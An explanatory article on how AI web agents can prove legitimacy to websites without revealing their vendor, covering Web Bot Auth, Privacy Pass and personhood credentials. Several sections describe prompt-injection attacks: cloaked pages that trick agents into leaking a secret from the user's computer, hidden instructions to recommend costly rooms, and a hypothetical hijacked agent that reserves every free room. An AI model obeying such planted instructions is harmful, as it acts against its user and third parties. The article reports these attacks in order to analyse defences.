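# Credentials that prove an AI agent is legitimate without revealing its vendor

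## How websites decide which automated visitors to admit

An AI agent is software, driven by an AI model, that acts on websites on someone's behalf, for example by reading pages, comparing offers, filling in forms or making payments. Its vendor is the company that provides it, such as an AI laboratory or a browser maker. Website operators want to know that someone is accountable for an automated visitor before they admit it, and a draft cryptographic standard lets an agent prove which vendor it belongs to. This proof keeps out impostors, but it also reveals the vendor to every website the agent visits, and a dishonest operator can use that information to show one vendor's agents a page that no other visitor sees. Cryptographers have built tools that might provide the same assurance without identifying the vendor. For example, an agent can use a one-time anonymous token or a group signature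 to show that some trusted organisation vouches for it without revealing its vendor. A cryptographic object that shows this kind of backing is called a credential.

Suppose a traveller asks a shopping agent to find a room in Lisbon for two nights, and the agent requests the list of available rooms from a hotel's website. Before sending the page, the hotel has to decide whether to admit this visitor, which may be a customer's agent about to book, a rival's program copying prices, or a fraudster's script testing stolen cards. Hotels often leave this decision to a security company such as Cloudflare, whose servers stand between many websites and their visitors. Here, "the site" means whichever of the two makes the decision.

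Agents are a newer kind of visitor than crawlers, the programs that search engines use to collect pages. In *The age of agents*, Cloudflare's August 2025 announcement, Lee distinguished the two by whom they work for. A crawler fetches and indexes pages for the company that runs it, while an agent does a task for the person who asked, such as booking a flight.

### Addresses, fingerprints, puzzles and accounts

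A web server receives very little information about where a request came from, so the site has to guess. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) sorts the available clues into what a visitor must send (above all its network address), what it chooses to send (such as a login or the User-Agent header, a line of text that names the browser), and what the server observes for itself, such as the time.

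The oldest clue is the visitor's network address. A site can limit each address to ten requests a second and block any that exceed it, or raise the limit to a hundred if it suspects that many people share the address. This works badly for agents because many run in rented data centres, where cloud companies put several tenants behind the same addresses and reassign them over time. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that a list of approved addresses is stale a week after someone writes it. A hotel that blocks a shared address turns away customers, but admitting it may also let in a price-copier that uses the same address. A vendor could buy its own addresses, but Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that these are expensive and may carry a previous owner's bad reputation. The User-Agent header is even less reliable, since anyone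 can type any name into it.

A browser fingerprint combines many details of a visitor's software and machine, such as screen size, installed fonts and plugins. People's computers vary enough for the combination to single many of them out. Agents vary much less because their makers build on the same few automation libraries, and Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, describes their fingerprints as uniform and easy to detect. *Whose Agent Are You?* (June 2026) sent six agent frameworks to a test site and recorded request timing, connection set-up, headers and on-page behaviour. It reports that a classifier using all these features told agents, crawlers and humans apart with 100% accuracy, though six frameworks on one test site are a small sample of the web. Even with a perfect classifier, the hotel would know only that a visitor is an agent, not whether anyone will take responsibility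 for it.

Some websites use a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Because the puzzle doesn't test whether an agent is honest, it can lose a hotel a booking by blocking an honest agent and still admit a dishonest one that solves it. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), in *Обмеження та заборони*, reported that human-verification checks at Walmart stopped Muse, Meta's shopping agent, although Walmart is one of Meta's partners and said it had not designed the checks to block Muse. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, says sites block some agents because security systems mistake them for scrapers, programs that copy a site's content wholesale.

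The hotel could instead require an account. That suits a returning guest, but a traveller comparing thirty hotels would have to register thirty times and tell each one who she is. Accounts also encourage people to give their passwords to software. InternetUA quotes JPMorgan Chase's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, calling it unsafe that some agents move money by using shared logins and reading the screen. The bank tries to block such agents. Cloudflare expects that if the other clues keep failing, more sites will require an account before they show anything.

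### Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth replaces the guess with a digital signature, which is a value that the signer computes from a message using a secret number called the private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can produce it without the private key, and changing the message makes the signature invalid. If a request to the hotel carries a signature that matches a vendor's public key, the hotel knows that the holder of that vendor's private key signed it.

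The draft by Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, lays down the following procedure.

1. The vendor creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a directory, a small file at a reserved place on a web domain that it controls.
2. The agent adds three header fields to its request. One gives the location of the directory. Another lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, the times at which the signature begins and ceases to be valid, and a short code derived from the key. The last holds the signature. It must cover at least the domain of the site the agent is visiting, so that nobody can take a signature made for the hotel and use it at a bank.
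3. The site fetches the directory, finds the key that matches the code and checks the signature. It stores the key, so later requests need no new fetch.
4. If the signature is valid, the site treats the directory's web address as the visitor's identity. It can log that address, limit it, admit it or block it.

The address of a large vendor's directory contains the company's domain, which effectively identifies the company. The site must tie each key to the directory it came from. Otherwise, it could be tricked into crediting a request to a vendor whose directory it had never opened.

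A valid signature provides only a narrow guarantee. An eavesdropper who copies a signed request can replay it until the signature expires. The draft recommends a limit of 24 hours, and Rijo reports that Cloudflare advises about a minute. A vendor whose private key leaks can only delete the public key from its directory and wait for sites to refresh their copies. A valid signature also does not show that the signer is honest. A fraudster can register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly, then switch to a new domain when sites begin to block the first. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest parties that want sites to recognise them. The hotel's confidence therefore comes from what it already knows about the name, and a valid signature from an unknown name is worth very little.

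Web Bot Auth is in use but is not yet a standard. Cloudflare published the proposal in May 2025. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, chartered a working group in October 2025, and the group adopted the document on 1 September 2026. Meunier and Major intend it for the IETF's Standards Track, but the adopted version is still a draft, which expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

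Some vendors already sign their agents' requests. Cloudflare's first list of "signed agents", in August 2025, included OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, the open-source agent Goose and two companies that rent out remote browsers. Amazon signs the browser traffic of its agent service. According to Rijo's explainer, Google calls its signing experimental, signs only some requests, and still advises sites to rely first on address checks. Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October 2026 without announcing it, and few of the agent's requests carry a signature so far, according to findings by the security company DataDome reported in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026).

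### What a site can do with the name

Many of the reasons websites want to identify an agent's vendor are fair. A hotel that recognises a vendor can judge that vendor's agents by their own record, set them a limit, sort its logs by vendor, and complain to the vendor when an agent floods the booking page. Reliable identification also protects honest vendors from blame for impostors that copy their User-Agent headers. Operators also have commercial and legal reasons to want vendors' names, and a grievance about the burden agents place on them. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reported that Cloudflare lists 14 problems with AI agents and argues that websites bear nearly all of them, though they see only the agent and not the person behind it.

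A site can also use the same name to exclude an agent. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), a draft that proposes an alternative, gives examples in which blocking harms the public: a shop blocks price-comparison bots, a housing site blocks bots that check it for discrimination, and a government site blocks bots that track police activity. The hotel could refuse any agent known for finding cheaper rooms elsewhere. An agent can at least detect a refusal and tell its user.

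A changed page is harder to notice. Meunier and Major list "providing different content to bots" among the uses of a verified identity. Most such differences are harmless; the hotel might send agents a plain table of rooms and prices instead of photographs. Altered content is a page changed for some visitors to mislead or exploit them. The hotel might quote one vendor's agents €160 for a room that everyone else sees at €140, leave out the cleaning fee, or hide a line of text telling the AI model to recommend the most expensive suite. If the traveller later opens the site in her own browser, she sees the normal page and finds nothing wrong.

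A site that wants to mislead agents can benefit from knowing their vendor, because models differ in what fools them. *Known By Their Actions* (2026), a study of how sites can recognise the model behind an agent, points out that a site operator who knows the model can choose manipulations already known to work on it. The operator could also pad the page to make that model use as much paid computation as possible, while serving everyone else the normal version. The study presents these as consequences of recognition and does not report observing a site doing either. A vendor's name is less specific than a model's, since one company may run several models, but it narrows the candidates to a handful.

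Zychlinski, a researcher at the software company JFrog, has shown that a website can mislead AI agents by serving them a page that people don't see. His internal test site gave people an ordinary page of technical documentation. When the server detected an agent, it instead sent a page that asked the visitor to prove itself with a secret stored on the user's computer. Zychlinski sent the coding assistant Cursor to the site with three 2025 models in turn, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the page misled all three.

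The test was small, with one site and one agent program, and the paper doesn't give the number of repetitions. It also didn't target particular vendors. The server used fingerprints to separate agents from people and sent every model the same false page. A test by the security company SPLX, which The Hacker News (2025) described that October, came closer to targeting vendors. Its site looked for the AI tools of named companies in the User-Agent header and served them a hostile version of a fictional designer's page. SPLX grouped the vendors together, but because the check already reads names, it would need only a small change to single out one vendor. CyberScoop, reporting the same test, noted that a scammer could show agents different prices or products, as in the example of the hotel's €160 room.

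How often real sites do this is unknown. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) covers a related practice, planting instructions to AI models in web pages. It reports about 15,300 such instructions across 1.2 billion web addresses, or about 13 per million. Most were invisible to human readers. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, they worked at most 8% of the time, and around 1% or less when the model received the page with its structure intact. These figures suggest that crude, untargeted traps are rare and mostly fail. They are a poor guide to targeted traps, because a crawler that does not look like a particular vendor's agent can miss pages that a site shows only to that vendor's agents.

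### Assurance without a name

Meunier and Major say that an agent that does not wish to identify itself should choose another protocol. Without one, the agent has to rely on its address, its fingerprint and the puzzles. But the hotel originally wanted to know whether anyone would take responsibility for the visitor, and a name is only one way to establish that. *Web bot auth Glossary* (Meunier, 2025), a draft that has since expired, already distinguished identifying a provider from attribute-based access, in which an agent proves some fact about itself without revealing who it is.

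These credentials often use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An agent could prove to the hotel that it holds a valid endorsement from an organisation the hotel accepts, without handing over the endorsement or any serial number the hotel could use to recognise it later.

How much the credential hides depends on the anonymity set, which is all the visitors that cannot be distinguished from the agent. If 50,000 agents from six vendors present proofs that look alike, and nothing else about them differs, the site's operator learns only that one of the 50,000 has visited.

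A website that admits agents without learning their vendors gives up some control over them. In the system that Rescorla and Barnes propose, a site can still cap each agent's requests and require agents to meet some criterion, but it cannot audit what a particular agent has done. Controls that depend on knowing an abuser's identity, such as a list of banned vendors, do not fit the design. Rescorla and Barnes warn that their draft has not had significant security analysis. Cloudflare, which has accepted anonymous tokens through Privacy Pass since 2019, knows of no widely deployed system that keeps a party anonymous while holding it accountable. It thinks such a system would probably need governance, rules and enforcement as well as cryptography.

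Can the hotel limit an agent, and block it after abuse, without learning which vendor made it? And does hiding the vendor's name stop the hotel from targeting that vendor's agents, when it can still see each visitor's IP address, browser fingerprint and pattern of clicks?

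## What a credential can vouch for

A hotel that asks for a "legitimate" visitor might want to know that the visitor runs on a genuine phone or laptop, that its software is an approved version, that a respectable company operates it, that its user pays for some service, that a real person sent it, or that it has behaved well before. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a fraudster can own a genuine phone, and an honest programmer can run an agent on a machine that no manufacturer would approve.

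The attester is the organisation that checks such a fact and vouches for it, and the issuer is the party whose key signs the credential. One organisation often does both. The facts differ in who can check them, what a fraudster must spend to pass the check, and what can still go wrong afterwards.

### Genuine devices and approved software

Manufacturers can build identifiers and protected code into a phone or computer and use them to prove what software it is running, a practice known as device attestation. In a June 2026 technical article, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, described two attempts to bring device attestation to the web. Apple's Private Access Tokens, in use since 2022, give approved devices one-time tokens to show to websites. Google's Web Environment Integrity would have gone further by attesting to the browser as well as the operating system and the device, but Google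 abandoned it in 2023.

Mozilla objects that Web Environment Integrity would have taken control away from users in two ways. The attester would have decided which devices and operating systems were acceptable, and each site could then have decided which browsers to accept. If most sites had kept lists of approved browsers, a new browser would have struggled to gain users, because people won't switch to a browser that sites refuse, and sites have little reason to approve a browser that nobody uses. Mozilla has an interest in this argument because it competes with Google's Chrome, but the makers of a new agent would face the same problem.

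An attacker has to buy a device to get this credential, which makes it expensive to pose as ten thousand visitors. Mozilla accepts that Apple's tokens have shown that rate limits are useful to sites. But the credential doesn't reveal who is using the device or why, so a fraudster with an approved phone and browser can still test stolen cards. Device attestation also works poorly for agents, because many of them run on rented servers, where there is no phone or laptop to vouch for.

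### Accounts, subscriptions and past behaviour

Mozilla's alternative, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), is based on the premise that bots do harm by operating at a scale no human could. A site therefore only needs to keep each visitor under a limit, without knowing who the visitor is or what software it runs. Attackers can escape a limit by creating new identities, unless the site ties the limit to something scarce. Mozilla suggests email addresses, phone numbers, paid subscriptions and even free accounts, which take some work to maintain. The company that provides the account or subscription would be the attester. For example, a VPN provider could vouch for each subscriber, so a site could limit subscribers individually instead of blocking the network address they share.

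A subscription costs an attacker as much as it costs an ordinary user. Mozilla counts this as an advantage, while Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, treats it as a weakness. Which view is right depends on the abuse, because the cost deters bulk copying much better than low-volume fraud. Suppose the hotel allows 100 searches a day per subscription, and the cheapest subscription it accepts costs €5 a month. The traveller already has a subscription, so she pays nothing extra for the credential. A rival that wants to run 100,000 searches a day needs 1,000 subscriptions, or €5,000 a month, which may be more than the hotel's price data is worth. A fraudster who needs only 50 attempts to find a working card pays €5.

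A subscription also doesn't show that its holder is honest. The hotel can look for evidence of honesty in past behaviour, and it can act as its own attester. In Mozilla's design, a site can raise a visitor's allowance as it gains confidence and lower it after abuse, without learning who the visitor is. Several sites can share the record, so that bad conduct at one reduces access at all of them. However, an attacker can behave well long enough to build a good record, then sacrifice it for a single profitable fraud. New visitors have no record, so the hotel needs another reason to admit them the first time.

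### Vetted companies

A Web Bot Auth signature from an unknown name would be more useful if a third party had checked that the name belongs to a real company, much as banks check who their customers are. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of identity systems for agents, mentions a commercial service of this kind, Vouched's Know Your Agent. Many claims about agents get no such check. Under A2A, a Google protocol that agents use to find one another, an operator publishes an "agent card" that lists the agent's skills and how to log in to it. The operator can sign the card, but no third party confirms what is on it.

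To obtain this credential, a fraudster has to form a company that passes the check or take over one that has already passed. A single approval can then cover any number of agents, so the cost per agent falls towards zero unless the attester also limits how many the company may run. Approving a company also reveals little about any one of its agents. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, which work like passwords for programs. A company whose agents share keys may be unable to tell which of them misbehaved.

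Mozilla would also let an agent's operator act as its own attester. This helps a large vendor, because the hotel already knows its reputation, but does little for a new one.

### A real person behind the agent

An attester can instead vouch that a real person stands behind an agent. The proof is useful only if each person gets a limited number of credentials, since otherwise one person could vouch for a million agents. *Personhood credentials* (2024), by Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, generalised earlier schemes into one design, as Porcelli recounts. A trusted issuer, which the design does not name, gives each eligible person at most one credential, and the person can prove that they hold it without revealing who they are.

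Porcelli proposes to build on the identity records of EU member states. EU law requires each of them to offer residents a digital identity wallet, an app that holds a state-issued identity record, by December 2026. The scheme has three steps:

1. Once in each period, an issuer asks the traveller's wallet to prove that it holds a valid identity record. It does not ask for her name or any other detail.
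2. The issuer signs a fixed number of tokens, *k*, without seeing them, so it cannot recognise them later.
3. When the traveller or her agent visits the hotel's website, the software spends one token. The hotel checks the issuer's signature, confirms that it has not seen the token before, and opens a session.

Porcelli sets five requirements for a "Clear Human Web" of sites that admit visitors this way:

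- A person vouches for every visit, and a person also vouches for every site.
- Nobody learns from the protocol who reads or publishes what.
- Nobody can link two visits by the same person, even if the sites and the issuer cooperate.
- A person can appear on any one site as at most *k* visitors in each period, and ideally as only one.
- A person may let a program act for them within that allowance.

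The last requirement, which Porcelli calls delegation tolerance, lets agents in. The hotel cannot tell the traveller from her shopping agent, and an agent that wastes her tokens leaves her with fewer. Adler and colleagues had already noted, as a limitation of personhood credentials, that a holder might hand a verified account to an AI agent. Porcelli accepts this and relies on the cap on tokens. A token therefore shows only that someone has used part of a limited allowance for the visit, not that a person is present.

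The cap can be loose. If a site accepts several issuers, one person can open up to N = k₁ + k₂ + … sessions in each period, with one term for each issuer. If a session allows R pages an hour and lasts T hours, that person's software can fetch N × R × T pages. If the hotel accepts two issuers that each give out 30 tokens a month, and allows two-hour sessions at 100 pages an hour, one person's agent could copy 60 × 100 × 2 = 12,000 pages of prices a month. The hotel can tighten R and T, but it does not control the number of tokens. The current wallet design also lets a user delete the pseudonym an issuer uses to count tokens and create another, so one person can collect *k* tokens again and again. An attacker who runs out can rent tokens from other people.

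The Clear Human Web is still a proposal, but World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, already lets agents carry proof that a person is behind them. World scans people's irises with its own device and says it has verified about 18 million people. In March 2026 it launched AgentKit, which lets those people delegate their proof to their agents (Snow, 2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*). According to AgentLair (2026), which provides email for agents, an agent sends it a signed proof, and it looks up the agent's cryptocurrency wallet in a registry, which returns an anonymous ID for the human behind the agent. An agent backed by a verified human gets three free emails before it has to pay.

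World also tested whether people could gain an advantage by running more agents. It offered 500 hats to verified people's agents, with a limit of one per person, and buyers in four countries claimed them all. According to Unchained's *World expands agentkit as it bids to verify the humans behind ai agents*, running extra agents did not get anyone extra hats. This kind of counting reduces privacy. Although the ID contains no name, AgentLair must recognise the same person each time to count their free emails. Porcelli's scheme forbids a site from linking visits in this way.

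It is unclear how many travellers could use such a proof. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported in April that World had struggled to persuade everyday internet users to sign up. The company is still trying to win over businesses. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman's World Debuts ID Verification for AI Agents* (2026) reported that on 18 October World announced what it called its first industry-specific push, to help businesses determine whether an agent represents an actual person.

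### Credentials that describe the agent itself

An attester can also examine the agent rather than the people or companies around it. An agent has no iris to scan. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) argues that an agent's uniqueness has to rest instead on its model, operator and declared capabilities.

In *AgentDID*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks several of these. Each agent receives a permanent identifier on a blockchain, and an issuer confirms who controls it. To check the model, the issuer sends the agent a new prompt and searches the reply for a watermark, a hidden pattern in a model's text that anyone can detect with public information. The issuer then sends test queries to the agent's tools and runs standard benchmarks. The sample credential records an overall score of 0.785 on the AgentBench test, separate scores for skills such as planning, and a link to the full report.

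Because these facts can go out of date, another agent can set a small task just before the two interact, such as summarising a text, looking up the date and computing a hash (a short code derived from the text). On a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, delays stayed within seconds and blockchain fees below one dollar. But this task checks the agent's tools and response time, not its watermark, so an operator might pass the issuer's test with one model and then switch to a cheaper one. Otsuka and colleagues describe another proposal that would add a hash of the model's parameters to the agent's identity document, so any change to the model would invalidate the identity.

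Each extra fact also makes the agent easier to single out. The proofs of the 50,000 agents from six vendors looked alike. If their credentials also name the model, and one agent in ten uses the traveller's model, 5,000 remain. If one in twenty of those has the same tools, 250 remain, and a benchmark score with three decimal places could easily leave one. When the facts are independent, a crowd of N agents shrinks to about N × p₁ × p₂ × …, where each p is the share of agents that match one of the facts.

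An agent that uses AgentDID can be singled out even without this arithmetic. It can choose which credentials to show, but whoever checks them must look up its permanent identifier to find the right public key, so any two sites can link its visits by comparing identifiers. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a credential in which a human owner grants an agent certain permissions for a set time. The credential contains fixed identifiers for both, which makes it clear who is responsible but also lets a site that receives it recognise the owner as well as the agent. Naming the model would also make it easier for a dishonest hotel to target the agent with altered content.

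### A hijacked agent and an honest hobbyist

Suppose the traveller's agent comes from a vetted vendor and reads a page of Lisbon travel tips before it visits the hotel's site. The page contains a hidden instruction to reserve every free room for the weekend, and the agent obeys. When it reaches the hotel, all its credentials are still valid. The vendor did pass the check, the traveller is a real person who pays for her subscription, and the model is the one named in the credential. Otsuka and colleagues explain that authentication establishes who is making a request but not what that party will do next. AgentDID includes a check that two agents hold the same record of their conversation, but this check could also miss the attack, because text the agent read elsewhere may not appear in that record.

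A limit gives the hotel better protection here, because it works without anyone detecting the hijacking. If each visitor may hold only two unpaid reservations, the hijacked agent can block only two rooms. Knowing the vendor's name would give the hotel someone to complain to, though it might not settle who pays for the empty rooms. Otsuka and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents.

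A hobbyist might write her own agent, run it with an open-source model on an old computer, and use it to compare hotel prices. She has no company to vet, and no manufacturer will vouch for her modified operating system. She could sign her requests with Web Bot Auth, but the hotel doesn't know who she is. Credentials about companies, devices and software can't help her, even though her agent is a better visitor than the hijacked one.

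Credentials about people would serve her better. Porcelli's scheme lets any program spend its owner's tokens, and Mozilla would let an agent carry its user's credentials, so neither requires anyone to approve her software. She would need only an identity wallet or a suitable account. If the hotel accepts no attester that will vouch for her, Mozilla suggests falling back on existing checks, such as a CAPTCHA or a new account. She could solve the CAPTCHA herself and give her agent the resulting credential. She would then be no worse off than today, as long as sites keep the fallback once most visitors no longer need it.

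### Who decides who may vouch

Every attester excludes someone. If most sites come to require a credential, attesters will in effect decide who may build a browser or an agent, as Mozilla feared with Web Environment Integrity. Schemes based on personhood allow software built by hobbyists, but they can still exclude some people. Porcelli acknowledges that the Clear Human Web excludes residents of countries outside the EU and people without a device that can run the wallet. A state could also cut off someone's supply of tokens by revoking their identity record. With World, a single private company controls enrolment.

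Mozilla replies that many attesters can compete. In its design, any website with a suitable relationship to its users could vouch for them, and each site, or the security provider it chooses, would decide which attesters to accept. A new attester could enter without a dominant company's permission. A VPN provider could vouch for someone whose device Apple does not approve, and a shop could vouch for someone who has no VPN but has a long-standing account there.

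This reply holds only if sites accept attesters they don't know well, and they have reasons not to. A careless attester lets in abusers, and because PACT hides which attester vouched for a visitor, the hotel can't tell which one to drop. It also can't give visitors from a strict attester more initial access than visitors from a lax one, since the difference would reveal who had vouched. Mozilla concludes that everyone's initial access would have to be based on the weakest attester on the list. Accepting another lenient attester therefore reduces what the hotel can safely offer all new visitors.

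Mozilla warns that sites might respond by accepting only a few attesters they consider safe, which would create new gatekeepers. It proposes to score each attester on the abuse that comes from its users, using encrypted reports that do not reveal which attester any one visitor used. Whether sites accept small or new attesters would then depend largely on how well the scores work. Mozilla's article presents the scores as part of a sketch that still needs rigorous privacy and security analysis.

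## Privacy Pass and Private Access Tokens

Once an attester has checked an agent or its user, the agent has to show the hotel the result. It can do this with Privacy Pass, a protocol for one-time tokens that the IETF published in June 2024. The agent chooses a serial number for the token, and the issuer signs the number without seeing it. The number lets the hotel notice a copied token. If the issuer chose the number, as it would for an ordinary signed certificate, it could tell the hotel whose token it was.

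### What unlinkability means

A credential is unlinkable if nobody can tie two uses of it, or its issue and its use, to the same holder. Davidson, Iyengar and Wood (2024), in *The Privacy Pass Architecture*, make this exact by considering everything a party sees when an agent passes a check, obtains a token or spends one, including the time and the network address. They set four goals:

- Given two visits, the site cannot tell whether the same agent made both.
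- Given two visits, the site cannot tell which request for a token led to which visit, even if the issuer and the attester help it.
- The issuer cannot tell which of the agents that might have sent a request did so.
- Given two checks, the attester cannot tell whether the agent wanted tokens for one site or for two.

"Cannot tell" means the party can only guess, so the protection depends on how many agents look alike. If only two do, a guess is right half the time.

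Unlinkability means that the token doesn't show the hotel whether the same agent came yesterday. The hotel still reads the whole request, including the traveller's dates. An encrypted connection hides those dates from eavesdroppers, but it doesn't stop the hotel from recognising her by her login.

Tokens do not hide a visitor's network address. Apple's iCloud Private Relay does, by passing traffic through intermediate servers, but a user who logs in remains recognisable on every visit. In *Private Access Tokens*, their introduction to Apple's token system, Iyengar and Foote concede that a site can still track visitors by address unless they use such a relay. If the traveller's agent is the only one at its address, the hotel can link its visits however good the tokens are.

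### Blind signatures

The American cryptographer David Chaum introduced blind signatures in 1982 as a basis for electronic cash that a bank could not trace. He compared them to an envelope lined with carbon paper. A customer seals a slip of paper inside, the bank signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the slip, which the bank has not seen.

A common version uses RSA signatures. The issuer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, private. To sign a message m, it divides mᵈ by n and keeps the remainder, s, as the signature. Anyone can check the signature by dividing sᵉ by n and confirming that the remainder is m. The issuer chooses d so that raising s to the power e reverses the signing step.

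Suppose n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and the agent wants a signature on the message 5.

1. The agent picks a random blinding factor, 2, and cubes it to get 8. It multiplies 5 by 8 to get 40, which leaves 7 after division by 33. It sends the 7 to the issuer.
2. The issuer raises 7 to its private power: 7⁷ = 823,543, which leaves 28. It returns the 28.
3. The agent divides 28 by its blinding factor and gets 14. This is the signature on 5.
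4. Anyone can check it: 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5 after division by 33.

The method works because (m × rᵉ)ᵈ leaves the same remainder as mᵈ × r when divided by the modulus, where r is the blinding factor. Dividing by r then gives mᵈ, the ordinary signature. The agent would have received the same 14 if it had asked the issuer to sign 5 without blinding it.

The issuer has seen 7 and 28, but never 5 or 14. Suppose that it also signed a blinded message of 13 for another agent, and that the hotel later shows it the token with message 5 and signature 14. If the issuer tests the token against both requests, it finds that the request for 7 fits a blinding factor of 2. The request for 13 fits a factor of 17, because 5 × 17³ leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 33. With numbers of realistic size, every request fits some blinding factor. Since each agent chose its factor at random, no request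 is a better match than any other.

More computing power wouldn't help the issuer trace a token, because its records don't contain the necessary information. Davidson and colleagues require every method of issuing tokens to keep the agent's message hidden even if someone breaks the underlying cryptography. A large quantum computer could break RSA and forge tokens, but it could not trace old ones. Replacing RSA would add substantial overhead. According to Cloudflare's *Policy, privacy and post-quantum* (2025), an experimental version of Privacy Pass built to resist quantum computers took 660 milliseconds to produce a 112-kilobyte signature, while blind RSA needs 256 bytes.

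The small example leaves out two protections. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out d, so real systems use an n about 617 digits long. A forger could also start with 14, cube it, and claim to hold a signature on 5. Real systems hash the message before signing it, so the forger would have to find a message that produces the right hash.

### From challenge to redemption

Cloudflare first supported an early version of Privacy Pass in 2017, through extensions for Chrome and Firefox. Users of Tor, a network that hides its users' IP addresses, kept getting CAPTCHAs. With the extension, a user who solved one CAPTCHA received several tokens and could redeem them instead of solving more.

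The finished protocol has four parties: the client (here the agent), the attester, the issuer and the site. Three documents in the IETF's numbered series, the RFCs, describe it. RFC 9576, by Davidson and colleagues, is informational and sets out the roles. The other two are on the Standards Track. RFC 9577, *The Privacy Pass HTTP Authentication Scheme* (Pauly, Valdez and Wood, 2024), specifies how a site requests and receives a token, and RFC 9578 covers how an issuer makes one.

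1. The agent asks for the list of rooms. The hotel replies with a challenge that names a type of token and an issuer it trusts. It may also list the sites where the token will be valid, and add a value that ties the token to this occasion.
2. If the agent has a stored token that matches the challenge, it skips to step 5. Otherwise it goes to an attester that the issuer trusts and passes a check, for example by logging in to an account.
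3. The agent picks a random 32-byte number, the nullifier (a "nonce" in the RFCs). It joins this to a hash of the challenge and an identifier for the issuer's key, blinds the result, and sends it to the issuer, usually through the attester.
4. The issuer signs the blinded message and returns it. The agent removes the blinding and now has a token.
5. The agent repeats its request with the token attached. The hotel checks that the signature is valid, that the token answers its challenge, and that nobody has spent the same nullifier before.

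The hotel learns which issuer signed the token, but not which attester performed the check. Apart from that, a basic token conveys only whether it is valid. The IETF draft *Issuance Protocols Public Metadata* (2026) proposes ways to attach further information that all the parties can see.

The check for reuse works because a nullifier has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. Two agents will practically never choose the same one, so a repeated nullifier means a copied token. The hotel has to keep a list of spent nullifiers until the issuer's key expires and share it across all its servers.

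The hotel could shorten the list by putting a fresh random value in each challenge and accepting only tokens made in reply. But then the agent has to fetch its token during the visit, and the timing may link the visit to the token request. If the hotel sends a challenge at 14:03:07 and the issuer signs only one token in the next second, the hotel and issuer can match the two by comparing records. Pauly and colleagues suggest that agents wait a little before spending such a token.

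An agent that collects tokens in advance avoids the timing problem, but users can pool or rent out stored tokens, as they can with Porcelli's. If tokens are valid at any site, a dishonest site can keep requesting them until the agent runs out. It can also forward the hotel's challenge to the agent and redeem the agent's token at the hotel. Tokens restricted to one named site prevent this theft, because an agent must refuse a challenge that names only other sites. The agent then needs a separate supply for each hotel.

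### Who can check a token

*Privacy Pass Issuance Protocols* (Celi, Davidson and colleagues, RFC 9578) specifies two ways to make a token. One is a blind RSA signature with a 2,048-bit key. Anyone with the issuer's public key can check it, so a hotel can start accepting an issuer's tokens without asking the issuer.

The second produces tokens that can be checked only with the issuer's private key. It uses a verifiable oblivious pseudorandom function (VOPRF), which lets the issuer apply its private key to a message it cannot see. The agent turns its message into a point on an elliptic curve, where multiplying a point by a number is easy but working out the number from the result is infeasible. It multiplies the point by a random number r, the issuer multiplies the result by its private key k, and the agent removes r. This leaves k times the original point, from which the agent computes the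 last part of its token. Checking the token means repeating the calculation with k, so the hotel must be the issuer, hold the issuer's key or ask the issuer to do the check.

VOPRF tokens take less time and data to issue than blind RSA tokens. In tests published in Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025), the issuer took 2.69 milliseconds to sign one blind RSA token and 0.26 milliseconds to process one VOPRF token. The messages between agent and issuer totaled 512 bytes for RSA and 128 for VOPRF, though Cloudflare used a smaller curve than the one in the standard. The site needed less than a tenth of a millisecond to check either kind. VOPRF tokens suit a company that issues tokens for its own services. The extra time and data that RSA requires are easier to justify for thousands of unrelated hotels, which could not all hold an issuer's private key safely.

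### Apple's Private Access Tokens

The Private Access Tokens that Apple gives to approved iPhones, iPads and Macs are Privacy Pass tokens with blind RSA signatures. Apple is the attester, and the first issuers were Cloudflare and Fastly. In *Replace CAPTCHAs with Private Access Tokens*, Pauly (2022) demonstrated the system by logging in to the *Financial Times* on two iPhones. He got a CAPTCHA on the one with older software but logged in without one on the phone with newer software.

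When a site sends a challenge, the device sends Apple a blinded request. Apple checks certificates held in a protected chip and confirms that the user's Apple account is in good standing. It can also limit requests, in case the device belongs to a "farm" of phones that someone runs for fraud. It then asks the issuer to sign. Each party sees part of what happened:

| Party | What it learns | What the protocol hides from it |
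|---|---|---|
| Apple (attester) | The device, the account and the issuer | The site |
| Issuer | That Apple vouched for some device | The device, the account and the finished token |
| Site | The request, its network address and a valid token | The device's identity and the account |

If an issuer served only one site, Apple could guess which site the user was visiting, so Pauly says that each issuer must serve at least hundreds of servers. Who sees the user's network address is less clear. Tatoris and Guerreiro write in Cloudflare's launch announcement, *Private Access Tokens*, that the device maker does not know it, but Davidson and colleagues list network addresses among the things an attester may see.

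The sources also disagree about collusion. Mozilla warns the attester and issuer could track users if they worked together. Educated Guesswork's *Private Access Tokens, also not great*, a blog post critical of Apple's system, says a single organisation could be attester, issuer and site, because the cryptography prevents it from linking a client's behaviour.

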